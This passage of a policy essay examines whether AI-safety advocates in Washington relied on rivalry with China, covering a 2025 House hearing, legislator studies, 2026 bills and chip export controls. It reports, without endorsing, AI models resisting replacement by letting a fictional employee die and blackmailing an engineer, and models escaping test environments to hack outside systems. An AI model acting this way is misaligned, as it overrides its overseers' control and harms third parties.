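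The plan uses national-security framing throughout and presents China as a serious rival, but its message to American officials is that trying to get superintelligence first is likely to end in sabotage. Hendrycks conceded that, as far as he knew, China was not yet thinking along these lines, so the deterrence he described was a forecast. His plan at least shows that an advocate could bring in Schmidt and Wang, two of the most prominent voices for competing with China, without asking Washington to race for superintelligence.

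### The hearing of 25 June 2025

The Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party exists because of rivalry with Beijing, so it is a good place to see what access the China argument could gain. On 25 June 2025 it held a hearing subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, opened by declaring a new Cold War. The transcript, House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), covers 100 minutes with three witnesses: the defence strategist Thomas Mahnken, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Beall had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, so his concern about China was not new.

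Beall had submitted two pages of written testimony, which the U.S. House of Representatives published. He began by welcoming the headlines about an AI race with China, then divided that race in two. One race was for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, and he thought America should win it. The other was towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time and our own creation". He wrote that any nation that built superintelligence in today's conditions could cause an existential crisis, though a hostile nation worried him most.

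Beall grouped his recommendations under the headings protect, promote and prepare. To protect American technology, the government should stop the Chinese military from buying, stealing or downloading it. To promote it, America should "dominate" by building and exporting rapidly and through "deregulation and acceleration". To prepare, it should recognise that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". Beall compared this to the superpowers' retreat from the brink of war in the Cuban missile crisis. He suggested a narrow dialogue with Beijing and possibly a treaty, if each side could verify that the other was keeping to it.

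A committee of China hawks thus heard a proposal for a treaty with China. That is about the best example that defenders of the China argument could hope for. But Beall's two races are hard to separate, because the same companies are running in both, using the same data centres and often the same models. When a member asked where the danger starts, Beall pointed to AI that can take over AI research and build its own successors. A company trying to win the commercial race has strong reason to build such AI, and deregulation would help it do so sooner.

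Beall's spoken statement put more emphasis on winning than his written one and was more cautious elsewhere. He promised a framework for "American dominance" and a military twice as lethal at half the cost. He left out the treaty, the Cuban missile crisis and the line about a race that can't be won, and he reduced the "existential crisis" to a "crisis". He can't have cut these for lack of time, since the spoken version was much longer. He kept the narrow dialogue with China but assured members that he was not suggesting "Facebook friend requests". He also asked Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control of AI systems and the risk that someone would turn them into weapons. This was a useful addition, because such testing would give the government information it lacked.

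Four of the fourteen members who spoke raised the possibility of AI acting against the people in charge of it. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it is safe". He also got Clark to confirm that a model in one of Anthropic's experiments had let a fictional employee die to avoid being replaced. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, was troubled by another experiment, in which Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to switch it off.

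Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI that does its own research and writes its own rules, sometimes in ways people can't control. But he asked Beall what red line "the Chinese" must not cross. Beall's answer applied to any country. Moran agreed and added that America had to win the race.

Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, came closest to making the shared-threat argument. She asked whether a loss of control by any state, "including our own", could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Her time had run out, so she asked for written answers.

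Clark repeatedly steered concern about AI back towards China. He told the committee that winning the race was necessary, but that safety had to be right as well. He then described the blackmail experiment on Anthropic's own model and concluded that "we can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China". When Dunn asked whether to be worried, Clark said no, because American companies look for such behaviour and publish what they find. He said severe risks could come from Chinese models, and Americans would not learn of them. Dunn replied that he wasn't sure he felt a lot better.

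Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, then asked Clark whether some high-risk uses of AI should face mandatory third-party checks. The question gave Clark a chance to support a binding rule after legislators had heard an hour of testimony that included blackmail and bunkers. Clark said it was too early, and that government and industry first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. There is a technical case for that order, since a mandatory test is of little use if nobody trusts it. But Clark also told the committee to expect truly transformative systems by the end of 2026, so waiting would leave very little time to pass a law.

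The race shaped other answers too. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, then asked whether safety would slow America down. Clark saw no trade-off so far and compared AI safety to airbags, which helped sell cars. Mahnken said too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" slow the country down. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an agreement like the Geneva Conventions, mainly to restrain America's adversaries, because he thought American companies already followed the norms on their own. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* reported that members insisted that the United States must lead.

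Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, written that week, was more positive, saying that members had shown an understanding of AI that would have been unthinkable months earlier. The transcript supports this for several of them. It is good evidence that members listened to advocates who framed AI as a competition, including when those advocates raised loss of control. It is weaker evidence that members listened because of China. The committee's purpose explains why the witnesses were testifying, but Krishnamoorthi and Dunn took their most alarming examples from Anthropic's published experiments on an American model, which could have frightened a committee with no interest in China just as much.

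### What the hearing led to

The one bill Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced that day was about China. Their No Adversarial AI Act would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to foreign adversaries, such as DeepSeek, unless the agencies obtained special approval. According to MeriTalk, a federal procurement council would also keep a database of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bill might protect government data, but it would give the government no information about frontier models built in America and put no limits on the companies that build them.

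The AGI Safety Act was supposed to deal with those. Krishnamoorthi announced at the hearing that he was working on it, and said it would require AGI to be "aligned with human values" and to obey the laws that apply to people. Nobody knows how to guarantee alignment, so much would have depended on the drafting. Some volunteers were thrilled. A forum post titled *YOU get to help the AGI Safety Act in Congress!* asked readers to write letters, meet legislators and suggest provisions, and one reader pointed out there was no text to judge yet. There is no clear record that Krishnamoorthi ever introduced the bill.

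That week, however, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked the witnesses how it would affect the race with China. Beall said that thousands of state bills would slow America down but that the public wanted guardrails, so ideally Congress would pass federal rules and override state laws at the same time. Clark also wanted a federal framework, but told Moulton that states should keep the option to act if Congress didn't.

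Moran is the best example of a lasting effect. In July 2026 he and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The homeland security secretary could order them to do so if a system was capable of catastrophic harm. Moran has also introduced a bill that would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* (Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran) refers to models that evade human oversight and speed up their own development, which is close to what he had asked about at the hearing.

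Both bills would count as safety-relevant policy if Congress passed them, and both would apply to American companies. The kill switch bill came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its own models had escaped, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). That disclosure is a more immediate explanation for the bill than anything Moran learned from Beall and Clark, though he may well have learned something from them that stayed with him.

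## Could safety get a hearing without China?

The first premise of the defence is that AI safety got no serious hearing in Washington until its advocates talked about China. A good test would be to send similar advocates to randomly chosen congressional offices, have half of them bring up China, and compare how many offices in each group asked for a second meeting. Nobody seems to have tried this. The closest study is an experiment in which state legislators were sent emails about AI in general, with nothing on catastrophe.

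### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

In late 2021 the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email every state legislator in the United States, about 7,300 offices. Each office received one of six versions, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI that December. Some versions told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control versions only described the think tank. Some emails presented AI as a matter of economic and geopolitical competition, including one with a story about the growing rivalry between the United States and China. Others presented it as a matter of ethics, including one with a story about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

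The Schiffs then counted who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended the webinar. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023) reports that stories raised engagement by 34 per cent over the control and expert information by 28 per cent. Legislators engaged with the ethics emails as much as with the competition ones. The Schiffs add in a London School of Economics blog article that this was true regardless of party.

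If China were the only way to get a legislator's attention, the competition emails should have drawn far more responses, and they did not. But the finding of "no difference" is less precise than it sounds. Suppose that 5 per cent of offices responded and that each framing went to half of the 7,300. Chance alone could then shift the gap between the two response rates by about one percentage point, so the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage of a fifth for the competition emails, which would matter to an advocate who got 12 meetings instead of 10.

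State legislators also differ from members of Congress. They aren't responsible for armed forces or trade policy, so China may matter less to them. Clicking on a link also doesn't commit them to anything, and the emails went out a year before ChatGPT. "Ethics" meant harms like Williams's arrest, which already had identifiable victims, whereas loss of control had none. The experiment is good evidence that state legislators would open an email about AI that didn't mention an AI race, but it didn't test an email about extinction.

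The Schiffs followed it up with a survey, which only 129 offices (about 2 per cent) answered, and with case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They wrote these up with Robin Jacobson in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), which concludes that neither party owned AI as an issue between 2019 and 2022. People who wanted a law could therefore attach AI to whichever established policy area, such as insurance or education, was most receptive, a practice they call "subsystem shopping".

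The China argument in Washington looks like the same practice, with national security as the friendly area. The state cases suggest that other areas were open at the time. Jacobson and the Schiffs also found that bipartisan cooperation got harder as lobbyists organised and AI became tied to subjects on which the parties already disagreed, so alternatives that were available to advocates in 2021 may have been gone by 2025.

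### What members of Congress posted

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected Twitter posts about AI by members of Congress from 2017 to 2019 and used text analysis to sort them by framing. The innovation framing was about growth and industry. The ethics framing covered bias, inequality, transparency, human rights and safety. The competition framing was mostly about losing to China.

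| Framing | Posts by members of Congress | Share | Posts by the public | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 417 | 28% | 925,642 | 19% |
| Ethics | 413 | 28% | 242,804 | 5% |
| Competition | 187 | 13% | 189,640 | 4% |
| All posts about AI | 1,477 | | 4,895,518 | |

In the years just after China published its plan to lead the world in AI, members of Congress posted about ethics more than twice as often as about competition. A post could fall under more than one framing, and at least 460 of theirs fell under none. Still, members could evidently discuss AI's dangers without mentioning a rival.

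Politicians' posts are a poor guide to what they do, though. In the middle of this period Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose 2021 report was largely about keeping ahead of China. Schiff suggests that when international competition is at stake, policymakers may rely more on military and economic specialists, whom they consult in private. Those conversations wouldn't appear on Twitter.

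Schiff also tested whether the public's posts predicted what Congress posted next. Posts about AI in general and about its economic side did, but posts expressing worry about ethics did not. Schiff cautions that the method can show that two groups' attention moved together but can only suggest causes. Still, defenders of the China argument can say that public concern about harm wasn't moving Congress in those years. The study hardly deals with catastrophe, and it mentions "AI safety" only as a framing that became popular later.

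### Meetings about extinction

The best evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe could get a hearing comes from advocates who gave them. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue between two web forum users, Orpheus and hath, covers the 50 to 70 meetings Orpheus had with congressional staffers in May and June 2023. The trip was Orpheus's own idea, though Orpheus worked at the Center for AI Safety, which approved it.

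Before going, Orpheus consulted between 10 and 20 people who worked on AI governance. The vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer about anything, and the few who had hadn't discussed AI risk. One prominent person told Orpheus not to go. As late as the spring of 2023, then, most of these people could not have known from experience what Congress would listen to.

Orpheus sent cold emails and was surprised by how many offices answered. The pitch was about "global security risks from advanced AI", and Orpheus also cited the Center's letter on extinction after it came out. Orpheus had expected staffers to laugh at the idea of extinction, but most had no firm opinion, and some were already worried about machines like those in the *Terminator* films. A few sent Orpheus legislation they were drafting, and staffers arranged two introductions to members of Congress.

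China did come up, but it was the staffers who raised it. Some asked how the country could regulate AI without losing to China, much as others asked about deepfakes or stifling innovation. Advocates needed a good answer to that question, but that didn't mean they had to open with China.

The meetings were warmly received but produced few prospects for legislation. In about a tenth of the offices, staffers said their member was very interested and might introduce a bill or help with someone else's. Orpheus counted roughly four staffers who both cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to move legislation. Many of the others thought the danger was real and were glad somebody else was working on it.

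Orpheus warns that staffers are polite to everyone. Most of those at the meetings were fairly junior, and they met a few months after ChatGPT's release, when offices badly wanted someone to explain AI to them. The meetings also didn't fully test how staffers would respond to concerns about loss of control, which Orpheus mentioned as one item on a longer list and would stress more another time. The pitch avoided China-competition framing, but it included the word "security" and so still used national-security framing in the wider sense.

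ControlAI, a British advocacy group, was blunter, briefing more than 70 members of the UK's parliaments on the threat of extinction from AI between late 2024 and May 2025. A little over a third sat in the House of Commons, about as many in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. One in three agreed to support its campaign publicly, which meant accepting that AI poses an extinction risk and calling for regulation of the most advanced systems. The policy adviser who gave the briefings writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (leticiagarcia, 2025) that people had told the group at the start that no lawmaker would sign anything so strong.

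ControlAI's adviser began with the 2023 letter and the Nobel laureates and company chiefs who had signed it, because a campaigner who simply says AI could kill everyone has to prove it. Some lawmakers assumed that if an AI system behaves badly, an engineer must have programmed it to, so the adviser explained that developers "grow" these systems more than they build them. A lawmaker's party made little difference, and experience with technology or regulation mattered more.

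A reader asked why the account never mentioned China, suggesting that American policymakers might pay more attention to a familiar threat. The adviser replied that China does come up in the meetings and that racing to build something nobody understands is neither desirable nor inevitable.

The British case shows that extinction is not too strange a subject for working politicians, but it is limited evidence about Washington. Britain isn't competing with China for first place in AI, so a British lawmaker who backs strict rules need not fear being blamed for losing the race. AI safety also had more cross-party support in Britain. A Conservative government had set up the AI Safety Institute, and Labour had promised to put it on a legal footing rather than scrap it. One commenter on the account observed that in America each party tends to assume that whatever the other did was bad. Signing a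 statement also commits a lawmaker to little, and the adviser concedes that the Labour government talks mainly about growth and that loss of control is not central to its message.

These results were self-reported by people who believed in their work, as were AE Studio's from its meetings with Republicans. Together they still count against the stronger form of the first premise, that only the China argument could get a hearing. In the early summer of 2023, dozens of congressional offices listened to a warning about extinction from a newcomer who had cold-emailed them. The results don't rule out the weaker form, that bringing in China would have made it easier to get a hearing, because nobody measured how much easier.

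### The moratorium vote of July 2025

The Senate gave the China argument a harder test in 2025. The budget bill the House passed in May included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Its backers, led in the Senate by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said that a patchwork of state rules would hold American companies back in competition with China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

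Opponents defeated the ban on state AI laws with arguments about children's safety online, performers who didn't want AI to copy their voices and faces, and the right of states to protect their own residents. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and performers. The deal collapsed when she decided the exceptions were too weak and withdrew. Seventeen Republican governors had already written to oppose the ban, so a senator could vote against it without looking soft.

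The margin exaggerates the opposition to the ban, because Cruz voted to remove it once it was clear that he had lost, and others presumably did the same. But the vote is a plain exception to Samm Sacks's remark that the word "China" can get anything done in Washington, since senators heard the China argument and put other concerns first.

Those concerns were more about harms like Robert Williams's arrest than about extinction. Safety groups campaigned against the ban, but there is little sign that fear of losing control of AI decided many votes. The vote left states free to act on AI safety, and some did. California has since passed a law under which a state agency will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models by 2028 (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). California's legislature took up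 the dangers of frontier models even though it has no say over defence or export controls, so rivalry with China can't be the only thing that gets legislators to do so.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic later warned that its own models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left the industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, a scientist who stayed at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon, writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans."

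Within days, lawmakers from both parties were calling for rules. Courtney Rozen of Reuters reported that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff and included some members who rarely say much about AI. Democrats led the calls, and a smaller number of Republicans followed. One Republican asked the Speaker for a special session. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack, and Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues from both parties to a closed briefing with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

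None of this depended on China. American companies had built the models that escaped, and the race that alarmed Coxon was between two of those companies.

But some of Congress's interest predated the incidents. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were already circulating a draft bill on frontier AI at the start of June, a month before the breach, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In the same week, PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) described a run of Democratic bills and attributed them to voters' worries about what AI was doing to their communities. OpenAI was also lobbying for safety legislation, emailing congressional offices on 9 September while members were reacting to Coxon.

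Voters, incidents, a resignation and a company's lobbying all pushed in the same direction within about three months, and it's hard to say how much each contributed. But the members who gave reasons mostly cited the incidents. On 19 November, 26 members of the House announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group that will promote bipartisan bills and bring in experts to brief colleagues. Its founding statement said that the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's disclosures had "underscored the need for Congress to better understand these risks" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). It also listed catastrophic misuse, loss of control and threats to national security.

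The caucus's founding statement improved on the Romney bill of 2024 by naming loss of control, which the bill barely addressed. The reasons Smalley reports include national security but not China. Only seven of the 26 founders are Republicans, though Smalley considers that number notable given the White House's opposition to regulation.

### The Senate's safety bill

The most serious attempt at a law in 2026 was a bill that Cruz was negotiating with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Work on it began before Coxon's resignation. In July, Thune described the bill as something he had worked on "for quite a while", and aides told Roll Call that it built on an AI innovation and accountability bill that he and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. The resignation may have hurried the senators along. According to LaCasse,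 people close to the talks told Semafor in September that it was a large part of the motive.

The negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", under which companies would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that they also wanted the government to be able to block the release of certain models, with a role for the federal courts. A few days later, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might get the power to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps. All of these measures would regulate American companies in ways that a chip ban does not.

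The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That made it harder to win over Democrats such as Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, who objects to overriding state laws if the federal standard is weak. She later proposed her own framework for catastrophic risks.

China then came back into the debate, this time as an argument against slowing AI development. Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters on 15 September that companies could slow down if they wanted, but there could be no moratorium on AI development, "because then we will lose our edge to China". President Trump had called the whole issue a "hoax". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that several bipartisan safety bills were circulating but none had enough support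 to pass. Republican senators had hardly discussed AI at their policy lunch that day.

According to that report, Trahan said her bill would put responsibility for AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it", rather than bury it in the national security apparatus. Part of her case for the bill was that security agencies would not be in charge. She was speaking at an event that also featured Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, which suggests that the audience for this approach isn't confined to one party.

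The Senate talks soon stalled. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass a narrower bill by unanimous consent. It would require a kill switch that the companies themselves would control. He said anything broader would be "impossible" before the November elections and probably after them (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said that the two parties hadn't agreed on the text and that a committee vote would have to wait until the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The one AI measure that Congress might plausibly have passed before the election was about electricity bills, and News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) called it relatively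 toothless.

No agreement appears to have followed by early December. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and the senators will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, though Trump can still veto what they pass. By late November, Democratic senators were debating how to set rules quickly, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

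House Democrats led by Bill Foster of Illinois and Ted Lieu of California have been pressing for a select committee on AI that could compel testimony. If the new House creates it, defenders of the China argument will no longer be able to say that there is no obvious committee to hear warnings about risks to humanity.

### How defenders can reply

Defenders of the China argument can fairly say that it shouldn't be judged by the conditions of 2026. When advocates were choosing their words in 2021 or 2023, no AI system had publicly broken out of a laboratory and attacked another company. Advocates had forecasts and thought experiments, which listeners could dismiss, but officials were already concerned about China. Once real incidents had occurred, anybody could get a hearing, so the fact that advocates no longer needed China by then proves little about whether they had needed it earlier.

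That is right about the incidents but understates what came before them. By June 2025, Anthropic's blackmail experiment had alarmed members of the Select Committee. Two years earlier, Orpheus had no incidents or such experiments to cite, only a letter signed by many eminent people. The letter got staffers' attention but led to little action.

Defenders of the China argument can also say that Congress understood the Hugging Face breach so quickly because people had spent years explaining AI to it, often in terms of rivalry with China. The best example is Nathaniel Moran of the Select Committee, who co-sponsored the kill switch bill, called for action after Coxon resigned, and is now one of the three chairs of the new caucus. If the China argument helped to bring in one of the few Republicans willing to lead on AI safety, it did something useful.

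But Moran is only one member, which is weak evidence for a claim about Congress, and he may have been curious about AI before he joined the committee. Other groundwork had little to do with rivalry with China. The Thune and Klobuchar bill came from earlier work on innovation and accountability, and the Obernolte and Trahan draft required developers to publish how they would handle catastrophic risks.

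The reply is more convincing about Republicans. They controlled the White House and both chambers in 2025 and 2026, and they were the minority in nearly every burst of concern about AI safety. An argument that worked only on Democrats would have achieved little in those two years. The Schiffs' experiment found no difference between the parties, but it was done in state legislatures in 2021, before AI became so partisan. It's quite possible that by 2025 an advocate needed to raise China, or some other conservative concern, to get a hearing in many Republican offices. The moratorium vote suggests that child safety and states' rights could also get them one.

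In September 2026 AI safety had about as good a hearing in Congress as its advocates could have wished for, but it still didn't get a law. The obstacles were the president, the congressional calendar and a dispute over state laws. If that much attention was not enough, the more modest access that the China argument gained in earlier years could have produced results only where the government was willing to act. The clearest case was in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, when the Biden administration restricted the sale of advanced chips to China.

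## Chip export controls as the main result

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department stopped American companies from selling their most powerful AI chips to China without a licence, and restricted sales of the machines that make such chips. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called the policy a landmark in relations between the two countries. People from AI safety had been writing about such controls for more than two years, and by 2022 some had worked on the problem inside the White House. The controls are the largest policy they can plausibly claim to have helped bring about with an argument about China.

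### From a commission to the White House

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence favoured controls early on. Abdelhady (2020) reported in *National Security Commission on AI Recommends Export Controls on Semiconductor Hardware* that the commission wanted limits on chipmaking equipment, preferably agreed with the Netherlands and Japan, which also make the machines.

At CSET, under Jason Matheny, who also sat on the commission, Saif Khan was working out how such limits might operate. He wrote *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020) with Carrick Flynn, who had studied AI governance at Oxford. They pointed out that China was spending tens of billions of dollars on chip factories that it could not run without American, Japanese and Dutch machines. If the three countries refused to sell the machines, China would have to keep buying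 its best chips from democracies. Khan and Flynn proposed that the democracies then withhold chips from particular buyers and for particular uses, such as advanced weapons and surveillance.

Matheny took the idea to the House Budget Committee that September. In his testimony, *Machines, Artificial Intelligence, & the Workforce* (2020), he cited Khan and Flynn's paper and asked for multilateral controls on the equipment, more than 90 per cent of which came from the United States and its allies. He also asked for federal money for AI safety research and for a national facility where developers could test AI systems.

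Khan gave the fullest version of the argument in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (January 2021). He wrote that if democracies controlled the production of advanced chips, they could ensure that technologies such as AI were "developed and deployed safely and ethically". He worried that without this control China might use them in destabilising ways, for instance by starting arms races. He recommended that the United States refuse licences for the most advanced tools, monitor where chips went and block dangerous uses, but otherwise "broadly permit chip exports to China for peaceful, commercial uses".

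Two months later, Khan told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee much the same. In *Advancing Effective U.S. Policy for Strategic Competition with China*, Khan (2021) asked for tighter multilateral controls on equipment, joint research with allies on AI safety, and cooperation with competitors, including China, to "avoid races to the bottom". In April 2021 he joined the staff of the National Security Council as a director for technology and national security. In its final report, published the month before, the commission had advised the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips, and NSCAI (2021) set out how to modernise export controls and the screening of foreign investment.

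### What the record shows

The best evidence of influence comes from Alan Estevez, who took charge of export controls at the Commerce Department in the spring of 2022. In WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* (2025), he said that White House officials began contacting him soon after he started, and he remembered a breakfast with Matheny and Tarun Chhabra. Chhabra had co-written a CSET paper on technology alliances in 2020. Several former officials told WIRED that his determination and skill with the bureaucracy were central to getting the chip strategy adopted. Estevez said that he and Chhabra argued constantly, though not about the general direction. Chhabra now leads national security policy at Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies that the controls hold back.

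Khan published the papers and then took a job in which he would have been expected to work on the subject. It is reasonable to infer that he helped shape the rule, but his part is hard to document. The left-wing magazine Jacobin relied heavily on connections like these in its attack on the people who wrote the controls. In *How Oct 7 Went Down, AI Avatars, Farewell My Concubine*, Slesinger tried to reconstruct how a small team inside the government had produced the controls, but admitted to having no inside knowledge of who was on the team.

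The rule also departed from what CSET had recommended. Khan wanted to control tools in agreement with allies and keep selling chips to civilian buyers. The administration cut off all of China from the best chips. It pressed other governments to adopt similar controls but went ahead without public commitments from them, according to the American Institute of Physics. CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* explains why the ban covered civilians. Earlier rules had barred sales only to military users, and networks of resellers inside China had got the chips to the military anyway. Khan may have come to support direct controls on chips once in office, since his 2021 brief listed them among its options, or more senior people may have gone further than he would have.

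Senior officials had their own reasons for the controls. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in September 2022 that staying a couple of generations ahead of China, roughly the commission's goal, was no longer enough. "We must maintain as large of a lead as possible," he said, as quoted in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). An official also told The Wire China that Chinese military exercises that August had not caused the policy but had made the need to act quickly clearer. The first Trump administration had already targeted the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE.

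Washington would probably have restricted more Chinese technology whatever CSET published. The specialists seem to have supplied the design of the restrictions. They knew which machines China could not replace and which chips mattered for AI, and few other people in government did. That is a real influence on policy, and it is better documented than anything safety advocates got from Congress. But they supplied the design to help keep China behind, and in its published reasons for the rule, the Commerce Department cited weapons design, military planning and surveillance, but not loss of control over AI.

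### How fewer chips for China could reduce AI risk

The safety case for the controls grew out of compute governance. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of specialised chips, which are much easier to count and withhold than ideas or data. The Cairo Review traces the idea to people working on AI alignment, including Jack Clark, who co-wrote a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. In this account, the worry was at first that anyone might misuse advanced AI, and it narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022.

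The rest of the argument is about lead time. If Chinese developers have fewer chips, they will train weaker models and fall further behind. American developers will then be under less pressure to hurry, and can use some of their lead to make their systems safe before making them more powerful. The conclusion depends on all of these steps, and the later ones are the weakest.

There is good evidence that the controls left China with fewer chips than it would otherwise have had. Chris McGuire, who had worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, urged Congress to tighten them further in McGuire (2025), *Protecting the Foundation*. The following month he estimated for the Council on Foreign Relations that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce only about 5 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and about 4 per cent in 2026, even on generous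 assumptions about its factories. If that is roughly right, China was falling further behind more than three years after the controls began. China trailed in spending too. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), which is critical of the controls, put China's expected spending on AI in 2025 at $98 billion, against $320 billion of capital spending by just four American companies.

Comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's overstates the gap in computing power between China and the United States, because some Chinese companies rent foreign chips in data centres abroad and others buy smuggled machines. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The controls have still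 made chips scarcer and more expensive in China.

It is harder to say whether fewer chips have meant a longer American lead. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, was roughly competitive with an OpenAI model and much cheaper to run. Phenomenal World sees a dilemma here for defenders of the controls. Either DeepSeek managed without banned chips, and the ban didn't prevent innovation, or it obtained them, and the ban leaked. The House Select Committee concluded that DeepSeek had bought them through intermediaries in Singapore. But even if the controls leaked, they could still have slowed China down. Jack Clark, who works for a competitor of DeepSeek, made this argument in May 2025, and its logic doesn't depend on his employer. He said that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power.

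The controls may also have given China a reason to make the products it could no longer buy. Reinsch (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, argued that limits on chipmaking equipment encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own tools and to shop in third countries, which would eventually hurt American suppliers. Defenders can answer that Beijing was already trying to build up its own chip industry. By Khan's figures, it subsidized the industry by about $15 billion a year before the ban. They can also point out that the rule still allowed sales of weaker chips, partly so that Chinese chipmakers wouldn't have the whole market to themselves.

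Khan and Flynn's original plan would have avoided some of this trouble. China would have kept buying foreign chips, leaving its own chipmakers with fewer customers, while a lack of chipmaking machines kept them from catching up. Once Washington banned the best chips as well, every Chinese company that wanted one became a potential customer for Huawei. The ban had a bigger immediate effect on Chinese AI, but it reduced some of the dependence on foreign chips that was supposed to make the policy last.

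Suppose, though, that the controls do add eight months to the American lead, and that three American companies are within two months of one another. None of them could use all eight months for safety work, because a company that paused would fall behind its American rivals after two. The companies could use the extra time only if they agreed to slow down together or the government made them, and export controls don't bring about either. Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead also supports Futerman's doubt that security officials would ever think the lead was large enough to give some of it up for safety work.

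A possible defense of the controls is that such an agreement would be politically impossible without a lead, but events in 2026 offer little support for this. The reasoning is sensible, since an official might let American companies pause if he thought China was two years behind, but never if he thought it was a month behind. Yet the controls had been in place for almost four years when Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium on AI development because the country would lose its edge to China.

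The controls could help even without American restraint, because a developer with less computing power is less able to build a system that it can't control. Fewer chips in China could therefore mean fewer places where a disaster might start. According to the Cairo Review, some Chinese models lacked the safeguards that companies such as Anthropic put around knowledge useful for biological and other weapons, though Anthropic apparently tested two of DeepSeek's models and did not think them dangerous. But when demand exceeds supply, American companies buy the chips withheld from China, and the worst incidents of 2026 involved American models. Moving chips from Chinese laboratories to American ones reduces the danger only if the American laboratories are more careful.

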